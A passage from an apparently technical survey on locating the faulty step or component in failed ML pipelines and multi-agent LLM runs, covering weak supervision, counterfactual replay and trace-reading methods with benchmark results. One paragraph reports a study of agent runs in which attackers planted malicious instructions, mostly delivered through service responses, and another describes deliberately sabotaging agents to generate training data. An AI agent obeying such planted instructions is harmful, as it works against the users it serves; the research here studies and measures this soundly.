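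FRACTAL extends the score-and-pool procedure in two ways. It adds loss terms based on prior information about each sentence, such as its similarity to the question or source document. It also adds a second round of training, on artificial sentence labels, which produces the model used for final scoring. Every sentence in a good response gets the label "good". In a bad response, the sentences that the first model scores as probably bad get the label "bad", and if there are none, the lowest-scoring sentence gets it. This keeps the sentence labels consistent with the any-fault rule.

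The results below are AUC values, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive instance ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The untrained scorer is the better of two simple baselines, text similarity and, where tested, an existing model that judges whether one text supports another.

| Task (dataset) | Untrained scorer | Response labels alone | FRACTAL | Trained on sentence or step labels |
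|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge steps in maths solutions (PRM800K) | 0.510 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 |
| Find unsupported sentences in summaries (AquaMuSe) | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 |
| Find unsupported sentences in summaries (WikiCatSum) | 0.639 | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 |
| Find sentences that answer a question (MultiSpanQA) | 0.631 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 |

Makhija and colleagues report that FRACTAL reaches up to 93% of the performance of full supervision with around 10% as many labels. That percentage overstates how well it works, because guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, would already reach 77% of the supervised AUC on the mathematics task. FRACTAL achieved about 61% of the improvement over guessing that step labels gave. On WikiCatSum, training on response labels alone did no better than guessing, and the full system barely beat the untrained scorer, so nearly all of its success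 there could have come from the prior information.

The low figures for mathematics may partly reflect a weak scorer. Makhija and colleagues used a sentence encoder followed by a network with only 73,728 parameters, and its AUC reached just 0.652 even when it was trained on 663,000 labelled steps. FRACTAL also scores each step separately, which Makhija and colleagues acknowledge loses useful context. Many mistakes in a calculation can be seen only by comparing a line with the one before it.

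Imperfect step scores can still help train a model. Makhija and colleagues used them as feedback to train a language model on mathematics, and the model got 24.2% of final answers right, compared with 18.9% when the feedback covered only whole responses.

### Robot movements

The same approach works on actions. *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated robot arms that stack blocks, make coffee or fit a part onto a peg. The arms use diffusion policies, which generate short sequences of movements by refining random noise. Small errors can accumulate until the task fails, and the only label is whether the robot completed it.

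Here the bag is one attempt at a task, and an instance is a short stretch of observations and movements. Wang and colleagues trained a gated-attention model to predict success or failure, then used its attention weights to label the instances. They labelled stretches with weights well above average (by two standard deviations in the main experiments) "failure-relevant" if they came from a failed attempt and "success-relevant" if they came from a successful one. They labelled all other stretches "irrelevant", and these outnumbered the relevant ones by more than ten to one. They then trained a second classifier on the three labels and used it during new attempts to steer the robot away from movements that resembled the failure-relevant ones.

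This changes the any-fault rule. A successful attempt no longer implies that everything in it was correct, because the model uses evidence of success in some attempts and evidence of failure in others.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with two versions of the robot's policy on each of eight tasks. The success rate rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in one, with an average gain of about 5 percentage points. On the peg task, one version improved from 62% to 72%. Single comparisons may be unreliable, because all the rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 attempts per rate, and the results use the best settings from a limited search. But the consistency of the gains suggests that the learned labels contain real information.

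They do not show that the highlighted moments caused the failures, because nobody marked the true moment of error and steering could help even if the labels were only roughly right. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may pick up an irrelevant feature that recurs in failed attempts. They also say the method needs a policy that succeeds reasonably often and doesn't yet suit failures that build up gradually with no single decisive moment.

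### Learning from successful runs alone

Another option is to discard the failed runs, since their labels don't show which output was faulty, and learn what sound steps look like from the successful runs alone. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents with a system called OAT.

An agent attempted 203 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for using software tools, producing 103 successful and 100 failed runs. OAT trained on 80% of the successful runs and used the rest to set a threshold. It represents each step by the internal activations of a language model, averaged over the step's text and compressed to 64 numbers. A neural controlled differential equation, which models how a quantity changes continuously in response to incoming data, learns to reconstruct the path these numbers follow in a successful run. In a failed run, each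 step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual numbers and the reconstruction.

OAT then flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above the threshold, which Yeh and colleagues set so that 20% of steps in the held-out successful runs exceed it. They tested both options on 88 failed runs in which they had marked the faulty steps themselves. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that were faulty and the share of faulty steps that the method flagged.

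| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One step chosen at random | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5 reads the trace | 0.181 | 0.515 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| OAT, three highest-scoring steps | 0.420 | 0.629 |
| OAT, steps above the threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 |

The large F1 gap between OAT and GPT-5 overstates OAT's advantage. The failed runs had about seven steps on average, so a method that always flags three steps will catch many faulty steps by chance. OAT's lead is smaller but still clear in AUC, which doesn't depend on how many steps a method flags. Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector that scored each step separately, came close to OAT. Most of OAT's advantage over GPT-5 therefore seems to come from learning what successful steps look like, and less from modelling how a run unfolds.

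OAT did better on the 184 traces of Who&When, the benchmark used to test FAMAS, although it had trained only on MCP-Atlas. After a statistical adjustment for the difference between the two sets of traces, its AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5. OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive error in 45% of traces, while FAMAS found it in 29% with a single guess. OAT needs no reruns and takes around a second per trace, including the time to extract the activations.

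A model trained only on successes never learns what failures have in common. If the retriever reads a scanned document for the first time and gets the right figure, the step may receive a high anomaly score simply because it is unusual. Conversely, a mistake that often occurs in successful runs will look normal, even in a run where it causes the failure. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a step OAT flags as anomalous did not necessarily contribute to the failure.

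## Correcting one component and rerunning the pipeline

Correcting a component's output and rerunning the pipeline tests whether that output caused the failure, whereas coverage scores and learned classifiers find patterns associated with failure.

Saying that the retriever caused a failure means that the run would have succeeded if the retriever had worked correctly. The log doesn't contain that run, so testing the claim requires correcting the retriever's output and rerunning the pipeline. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) gives an example with three logged runs of a pipeline that trains a classifier. Two runs used version 1.0 of a software library and scored 0.9 and 0.8. The third used version 2.0 and a different learning algorithm, gradient boosting, and scored 0.2, so either the library or the algorithm could be at fault. The paper's tool, MLDebugger,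 runs the missing combinations. Gradient boosting reaches an acceptable 0.7 with version 1.0, while the other algorithms fail with version 2.0, so the fault is in the library.

A larger log might contain the missing combinations, but it can still mislead. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 24,000 agent runs in which attackers had planted malicious instructions. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had reached the agent through responses from services, but 84.6% of the tasks used that route to begin with. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds of success by that route were 1.15 times the odds by other routes, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that the route matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should support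 the claim with actual reruns, or with a method that reruns have validated.

### Correcting an image-captioning pipeline

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied the idea to a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three components:

- The **visual detector** lists words for what it recognises in the image, with a score for each. (It uses multiple-instance learning.)
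- The **language model** composes the 500 likeliest sentences from those words, without access to the image.
- The **caption reranker** compares the sentences with the image and picks the best match.

Crowdworkers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 randomly chosen images and found 57.8% satisfactory. They then corrected the components' outputs. For the detector, they added and removed objects and activities. For the language model, they marked clumsy or nonsensical sentences without seeing the image, and the researchers removed those sentences. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers rate the new captions.

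| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% | $900 |
| Caption reranker | 73.6% | 27% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% | $1,600 |

In the experiment, improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, contrary to what the system's designers had assumed. The most expensive corrections were the least useful.

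These gains measure the effect of particular corrections, not how often each component errs. The reranker makes the final choice, so correcting it changes the caption directly and can also compensate for earlier mistakes. This correction can help only if one of the ten captions is good, as was true for 80.8% of the images. Workers could delete the language model's bad sentences but not write better ones, so the 3% gain may understate what a better language model would contribute.

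### Entangled components and corrections that backfire

The system captioned a picture without a blender "A blender sitting on top of a cake". Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) use this example in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* to show why blame is hard to assign. The detector had listed "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57. The language model used the word in an implausible sentence, which it ranked 108th out of 500. The reranker chose that sentence despite the low score of its main word. All three components contributed to the error, and a better output from any one of them might have prevented it.

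Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled. In other cases, correcting either of two components alone does not help, but correcting both produces a good result. An engineer who tests components one at a time would wrongly clear both. Finding these cases requires testing combinations, of which there are 7 for three components and 1,023 for ten. Averages may not reveal them. In the captioning experiment, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, but the corrections could still have overlapped on some images while other images needed two at once.

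The second obstacle is that a correction can make the result worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed "computer", and the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Workers removed "computer", and the remaining words, including "glasses", received the maximum score. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", although the picture contained no person. The language model had assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses, so it added a person.

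Kästner and colleagues note that models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. Correcting those mistakes can then make the models' outputs worse. So even if a run still fails after one component's output is corrected, the original output may have been wrong.

### Why an average gain does not explain a single failure

Suppose an engineer randomly assigns tasks to an old and a new retriever. Runs with the old one fail 40% of the time, and runs with the new one fail 30% of the time. With enough runs, random assignment rules out harder tasks as the explanation, so the new retriever is better on average. But this comparison doesn't show how many of the old retriever's failures the new one would have prevented.

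Every task belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it would fail with each retriever. (For simplicity, each combination of task and retriever has a fixed outcome.) The two failure rates fit very different group sizes, for example these two for 100 tasks:

| | Fewest old failures saved | Most old failures saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fail with both retrievers | 30 | 0 |
| Fail only with the old one | 10 | 40 |
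| Fail only with the new one | 0 | 30 |
| Succeed with both | 60 | 30 |

Both columns contain 40 failures with the old retriever and 30 with the new one. In the first, the new retriever fixes 10 of the 40 old failures, or 25%. In the second, it fixes all 40 but causes failures on 30 tasks that succeeded with the old one.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity (PN): the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both did occur. If p is the old failure rate and q the new one, random assignment gives these bounds:

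max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

The lower bound follows because the share of tasks that fail only with the old retriever must exceed the share that fail only with the new one by p − q. The upper bound follows because every saved task must fail with the old retriever and succeed with the new one. Here the bounds are 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% and 0.40 / 0.40 = 100%. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, however many runs there are.

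One such assumption is that the new retriever never breaks a run that the old one would have got right. The new retriever would then have saved exactly 25% of the old failures. But the teddy bear caption shows that improvements can break runs that worked, and Nushi and colleagues found slight deteriorations among captions that had been satisfactory. A larger improvement also narrows the range. If the new retriever failed only 5% of runs, it would have saved at least 87.5% of the old failures.

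An engineer can run the same task with the original retriever and the corrected one, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. If the pipeline always behaved identically, comparing the two runs would show whether the retriever caused the failure. With language models, however, the second run may differ for reasons unrelated to the retriever.

### Replaying one failed run

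Replay reduces this problem by keeping everything before the correction as it was. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use it to search for the decisive error:

1. A language model receives the trace, any error messages and the right answer to the task.
2. Beginning with the first step, it proposes a minimal correction that should not reveal the whole solution.
3. The system continues from the corrected step until it reaches a new outcome.
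4. If the run now succeeds, that step is the decisive error. If not, the search moves to the next step.

Zhang and colleagues combined the results with runs in which they had deliberately introduced faults, for a total of more than 2,000 examples. They used these to train a small model to identify the decisive step from the trace alone.

In the accounts example, the search should stop at step 3, where the retriever returned a forecast. But a model given the correct answer, 15%, might add "use reported figures, not forecasts" to the planner's plan, even though the plan was already good. The run would then succeed, and the search would wrongly attribute the failure to the planner.

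The search can also stop at the wrong step by chance, because the published algorithm tries each step only once. Suppose a rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding after a useless correction, only because the models behave differently the second time. If the real error is at step 10, the probability that the search stops too early is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

### How newer debuggers choose a correction

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test only suspected errors instead of every step. A language model divides the trace into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and picks out the likely error in each. It rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point, and the system runs from there three times. These reruns succeeded 18% of the time on two sets of harder tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on mathematics problems.

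On the harder sets, about 60% of the guesses remained inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction. In one case, DoVer told a web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases. Testing an instruction therefore also tests whether the component can follow it.

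*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) generates three corrections for each step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. It reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). On three of the four benchmarks, however, a model predicted the outcome of the corrected run instead of executing it. The correcting model also received the right answer, with instructions not to use it directly. Without that answer, the repair rate on one search benchmark fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%, so the repairs there may have depended more on the supplied answer than on correcting the faulty step. On mathematics and programming tasks, removing the answer did not lower the repair rate.

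*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well models can repair an agent's failures in a simulated online shop, where the agent handles refunds, product recalls and stock. The diagnosing model knows that the run failed but not why, and may replace only one action. The benchmark removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the model cannot use it to pass instructions to the agent.

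### Separating a repair from a lucky rerun

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems and repeated each task from the beginning to see how often the failures recurred. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Their replay tool, SymTrace, raised this to 81% by feeding the recorded model and tool responses back into the system up to a chosen point. Up to three complete reruns repaired at most 6.9% of the failures, while a single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2%, which suggests that a correction can do more than simply rerunning the task.

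Canale and Soulis subtract the effect of that second chance. They continue the run five times after the correction and five times after the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The placebo is needed because replaying the agent's own action from a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, gained 51.3 percentage points over the placebo on 62 failures, but no difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The study included only repeatable failures, so the results don't cover occasional ones.

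In one 44-step run, the agent failed to send a customer the required email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and seven of these corrections succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. If that correction made no difference, all three successes would occur in the corrected continuations about 8% of the time. Another model changed a refund at step 42, but this never succeeded, while the original action led to success three times.

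A successful repair doesn't show where the error began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes a test that needs no corrected output. The same model repeats the decision at one step and the run continues from there. Doing this many times shows how often the run still fails. Repeating an early step also means repeating all later ones, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still changes the failure rate by a statistically clear amount. In the accounts run, repeating either the planner's step or step 3 gives the retriever another chance to find the reported figure. Repeating the code tool's calculation gives 20% again, so Shah's rule selects step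 3. But if the retriever always picked the forecast, repeating its step would change nothing and the test would miss the fault.

Shah uses Shapley values for failures that occur only when two steps both go wrong. These values average a step's effect over different combinations of fixed and repeated steps. In a synthetic example with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant step, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame to the responsible steps and about 0 to the third. Shah validated both methods only on artificial examples with known causes.

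All these comparisons depend on restoring the earlier state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference. The final outcomes were the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem. More repetitions don't necessarily help either, because averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026). Canale and Soulis guard against such errors by checking that every recorded observation recurs exactly before they apply a correction.

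### Cost, side effects and the right output

The failed runs in ReplayRCA had 66 steps on average. Testing every step with five corrected and five placebo continuations would take 660 partial runs, whereas testing one suspected step takes ten. It therefore makes sense to identify suspected steps with a method that needs less computation, then check them by replay. Even so, Canale and Soulis used small models as agents, because continuing the runs with a leading model would have required 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Preparing a pipeline for replay can also lower its accuracy. CausalFlow requires agents to record their work in a structured format, and on school mathematics the agents using this format got 75.0% of answers right before repairs, compared with 88.1% for a model answering freely. Repairs raised their accuracy only to the same 88.1%.

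Rerunning is harder still when a pipeline acts on the outside world, because an engineer cannot unsend an email or repeatedly issue real refunds to test a theory. Recorded responses solve the problem for steps before the correction, but afterwards the pipeline may take actions that have no recorded response. Luan and colleagues therefore require that any relevant outside state be reset, isolated or restored, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Replaying such a pipeline requires a realistic test copy of the systems it acts on. The accounts pipeline only reads documents, so the engineer mainly has to keep them unchanged.

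Correcting a component's output also requires someone to know what it should have produced. Kästner and colleagues contrast captioning with tax software, where rules determine whether each intermediate amount is correct for the inputs it depends on. Captions have no such rules, and people may disagree about which caption is good. The engineer can avoid needing a corrected output by replacing the component with a better one or repeating its decision, but still needs a reliable judgment of the final result.

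Even when the facts are clear, "correct" can mean correct for the inputs a component received or correct for the user's question. The code tool's 20% is correct only in the first sense. Nushi and colleagues largely used that sense for the language model, hiding the image from the workers so they could not use information the component lacked.

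## Reading the trace for the error

An accountant could find the error by reading the trace of the failed run, without repeating the run or comparing it with others. Step 3 gives 480 million for 2024, and if the trace includes the page that the retriever found, the heading "Outlook" shows that the figure is a forecast. Steps 4 and 5 only pass the wrong value on. A language model can also read the trace and tell a forecast from a reported figure.

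A trace contains far more information than an outcome flag. Many errors appear in the text as a contradiction, for example between an output and its source or between an action and the agent's instructions. Reading one failed run can therefore be enough to find the faulty component, even if the failure never happens again. Reading can also distinguish the planner's errors from the writer's, because the two components produce quite different text even though they always run together.

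*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run where anyone who reads the log can see where the error came in. A user asked how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find the price per bottle, and a validation agent then used a price it had assumed. The validation agent later noted that the price needed checking, but the run still ended with a wrong answer.

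On some questions, models already judge almost as well as people. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether they can tell if a programming task failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running code and tests, reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. But choosing between the agent and the task is a much coarser question than which of 50 steps went wrong.

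### The first benchmark

Who&When, the benchmark behind the comparison of FAMAS and OAT above, appeared in May 2025. Its 184 failed traces come from 127 systems. Software assembled a new team of agents for each of 126 tasks. The other 58 traces come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with a fixed team. The experts who marked the decisive steps discussed the cases they were unsure about.

The benchmark paper tests three ways of prompting a model to find the error. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers decisive. In binary search, it chooses the half of the trace that contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. For a 64-step trace, all-at-once takes one call, step-by-step takes up to 64, and binary search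 takes six. However, one wrong choice in binary search rules out the right step. If the model chooses the correct half 80% of the time, it gets all six choices right only 26% of the time.

The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% in identifying the step. Ge and colleagues report that random choice finds the right step in 14.4% of the same traces, so these first attempts were no better than guessing at identifying the step.

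### More systematic reading

Later methods give the model a procedure to follow. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, designed one to avoid blaming steps for inherited errors:

1. A model writes down how the task should be solved and what could go wrong. It sees the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so a plausible mistake in the trace cannot mislead it.
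2. It summarises the trace at two levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
3. It labels how these steps affect one another. For example, a later step may build on an earlier one, correct it or ignore it. FALAT drops steps whose errors never reach the final answer.
4. For up to three remaining candidates, the model judges whether a correction would have led to the right answer. It chooses the earliest step that passes, then compares it with the two steps on either side.

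In the accounts run, stage 3 should rule out the planner's confusion of dollars and euros, because it does not affect a growth percentage. The code tool and the writer build on step 3, so the retriever is the remaining candidate. In stage 4, the model only predicts the result that a replay would measure.

Rafi and colleagues compared FALAT with other methods that read the trace on Who&When. CHIEF is an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes, and AgenTracer is the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on labels from replay and planted faults.

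| Method (model) | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading (GPT-4.1) | 59.5% | 21.9% | 37.9% | 3.4% |
| Direct reading (Claude Sonnet 4) | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 18.9% |
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF (MiniMax 2.5) | 54.8% | 37.3% | 51.0% | 17.0% |
| FALAT (MiniMax 2.5) | 68.0% | 46.0% | 66.3% | 25.9% |
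| FALAT (DeepSeek V3.2) | 59.7% | 38.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |

When both used the same model, FALAT found more decisive steps than CHIEF on both kinds of trace. The summaries seem to matter most. Removing them lowered the score of a version using GPT-5.4 Mini from 42.0% to 31.7% on the generated teams.

FAMAS, which compares reruns of the failed task, found 23.8% of the faulty steps for the generated teams, about half of FALAT's best result. On the longer traces from hand-built teams, FAMAS did better, finding 41.4% while FALAT found at most 29.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the two used different language models, but it suggests that statistics over reruns can still add to what reading finds when traces are long.

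Rafi and colleagues also measured how often FALAT chose a step within five of the marked one. Its best result on the hand-built traces was 53.4%. That window covers up to 11 steps, so a random guess would also land in it much more often than the 4.2% of the time it picks the exact step.

Other designs have the model check its own work. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues mention ErrorProbe, which pairs an analyser with a verifier that improves itself.

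### The newest models

The 13 models in the replay test by Canale and Soulis included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their scores measure whether a proposed correction worked, so they can't be compared with the percentages above. Every model could repair some of the failures from reading the trace alone. Their corrections raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points over the placebo, and only five of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model.

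Individual diagnoses were much less stable than these averages. Two models chose the same step in 62% of comparisons. When GPT-6 Luna was asked twice about the same runs, it chose the same step 74% of the time. Longer reasoning helped some models more than others. With about 12 times as many reasoning tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 improved from 32.3 to 47.4 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 4.5 points, which could be chance.

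Models that read traces can rank differently when scored on matching a marked step than on repairing the run. Canale and Soulis labelled each run with the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched this label most often, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them. The differences in repair scores may be due to chance, but the two scores were only moderately correlated (0.43).

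A reader can also match the labels by knowing where errors usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied runs in which agents often failed by leaving something out and the step labelled as the error tended to be near the end. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse because it tended to choose an earlier cause. The shortcut doesn't help with repairs. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

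Low scores for reading the trace may partly reflect the tests. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, while benchmarks usually accept only one. It argues that such limitations largely explain why earlier work concluded that language models do poorly at finding the cause of a failure.

### Where trained readers get their labels

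Unlike a general-purpose model, a specialised reader needs training examples, and expert labels are expensive. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated labelled examples by planting errors in successful runs from six multi-agent systems, on tasks such as mathematics, programming and web research. A language model sabotaged one or more agents, either by altering what an agent was told or by replacing its reply with a faulty one. Kong and colleagues kept only the runs that then failed, and labelled each with the sabotaged agents and the types of error planted. This produced 9,533 labelled failures.

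They trained readers on this data in three ways. Supervised training teaches a language model to reproduce the labels, and reinforcement learning gives it partial credit for naming the right agent or type of error. The third method uses multiple-instance attention to learn which turns of a run provide evidence for the label. That label already names the faulty agents, not just the outcome, so the method has much more to learn from than an operator's log would normally provide.

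*Who&When Pro* extends the planting approach to 12,326 failed traces from 26 benchmarks, including tasks with images and video. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then introduces an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains a reader on part of this data, *Who&When Pro* covers 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error, and keeps only errors that turn success into failure. This gives the labels a causal basis that expert opinion lacks. A harmless planted error could still be labelled as the cause if the agent then failed by chance, unless the continuation is as reliable as the original run.

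The larger worry is that planted errors differ from natural ones. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* trained a small graph network, AFANet, on the AEGIS data. Each turn is a node, linked to the turns before and after it and to the same agent's other turns. Its features include the meaning of its text and how much it differs from the rest of the conversation. The network passes information along the links, pools each agent's turns and predicts whether that agent was faulty.

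| Reader | Agent F1, AEGIS test set | Agent F1, Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 35.8% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised training by Kong and colleagues | 76.5% | 51.1% |
| AFANet | 74.2% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 42.0% | 55.6% |

AFANet has only 65,000 trainable parameters and processed the AEGIS test set in about a second, not counting graph preparation, while the 14-billion-parameter model took six minutes. AFANet did almost as well on planted errors, but on Who&When it fell well below models with no special training, and training barely helped the larger model there. This may be because both models learned to spot signs of sabotage, such as a reply that doesn't fit the conversation. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* repeated the supervised training of the 14-billion-parameter model and reached only 41.0% on the AEGIS test set, so the 76.5% may be hard to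 reproduce.

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, took labels from replay instead. Their program removed one event at a time, such as a message or a tool call, from a recorded run and measured how much the rest changed. They then trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict which events had the largest effects. The trained model uses 13 features that take little compute, such as how central an event is in the flow of messages, and needs no language model calls. On types of trace it had not trained on, it found 93% of the most influential events when given five picks, compared with 45% for random picks.

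An influential event may not be faulty. For example, removing the correct 2023 figure from the accounts run would also spoil the calculation. Even so, the ranker's step accuracy on Who&When is 36.5% for the generated teams and 24.1% for the hand-built system, not far behind FALAT. Simple features of a trace's structure therefore seem to account for much of current readers' accuracy on this benchmark.

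In Xia and colleagues' method, AgentLocate, a model proposes which agent and step caused the failure, and three evaluators with different prompts review the proposal and state their confidence. The evaluators' reasons and their weighted vote become training data for the first model. The method uses no planted errors or replays. On the generated teams, it raised the step accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.0% to 38.1%, and its agent accuracy from 31.0% to 69.0%. However, the evaluators were copies of the same model and saw its first answer, so their opinions were hardly independent. The test was also small, as all the percentages are multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 traces. If so, the 38.1% represents 16 correct steps out of 42, which is compatible with a true step accuracy anywhere from about 25% to 53%.

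### What each agent was told

Who&When records the agents' outputs but not the inputs they acted on. If the retriever returns a forecast, its output alone doesn't show whether the planner asked for one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, that includes the missing information. It has 220 failed traces from three systems: Magentic-One, the coding agent SWE-Agent, and a system that assembles teams automatically. Each trace contains the exact prompt and history the model received at every step, along with tool records and a description of the system. They then hid parts of this information from a model that read each trace all at once.

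| What the reader received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% |
| No description of the task and system | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs to the steps | 54% | 18% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% |

When the logs contain only outputs, the results are close to those of the original Who&When study, which suggests that incomplete logs were one reason for its low scores. Accuracy drops much more for steps than for agents. A reader that could look up parts of the trace as needed did slightly better, identifying 66% of agents and 30% of steps. Letting it also rerun the system to test possible errors raised the step figure to 33%. Both methods were given the correct answer to the task; without it, they found 26% and 28% of the steps.

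TraceElephant also uses a different rule for assigning blame. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, the annotators blame that component, because the run could still have recovered until then. Suppose the accounts pipeline had a checker that compares every figure with the published accounts. TraceElephant would blame the checker for letting the forecast through, while a search for the earliest useful correction would identify the retriever.

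### What reading costs and which errors it misses

Reading a trace takes much less computation than rerunning the pipeline. The traces in Canale and Soulis's test averaged about 14,000 tokens, and the models produced between 1,400 and 42,000 tokens per diagnosis. FAMAS needs 20 new runs for each diagnosis. Reading also has no side effects, so an operator can use it on a pipeline that sends emails or issues refunds.

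Reading the trace for the error requires the trace's full contents, which default logs usually omit. An operator who recorded outputs but not prompts has the setup that performed worst in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Training a specialised reader usually also requires labels for the faulty step or agent, which can come from people, planted errors or replays, although Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues train theirs on failed runs without step labels.

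The error must also be visible to the reader. On Magentic-One traces in TraceElephant, readers found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until later steps fail, whereas a late error often contradicts something already in the trace. Xia and colleagues found that readers often blamed verification and web-browsing agents, where earlier mistakes first become noticeable.

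This bias matters to an engineer who reads many failed traces and counts how often each component gets the blame. Random misjudgments would largely even out between components, but a tendency to blame late steps would not, so the writer could get the most blame even if most errors began with the planner. The count would also miss every error in a run that succeeded.

Omissions are sometimes easier to find. In 17 of the failures Canale and Soulis studied, the agent never opened an image that it needed. The readers repaired these more often than failures in which the agent had looked at the images, because they only had to tell the agent to open the file. Even models that could not process images did well on these failures.

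A wrong value is harder to find when nothing in the trace contradicts it. If the log gives the 480 million without its source, even a very capable reader cannot tell from the trace that the figure is wrong, and neither can a trained classifier. The reader would have to look up the figure in the published accounts.

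## Whether a model that predicts failure also locates it

Suppose an engineer trains an attention model on runs labelled only by outcome, and it correctly predicts the outcome of 95% of new runs. In one failed run, the largest attention weight falls on the retriever's second output. Users of such models commonly take this to mean that the output caused the failure. Critics object that the 95% measures only how well the model predicts the outcomes of whole runs, which doesn't ensure that the largest weight falls on the output responsible.

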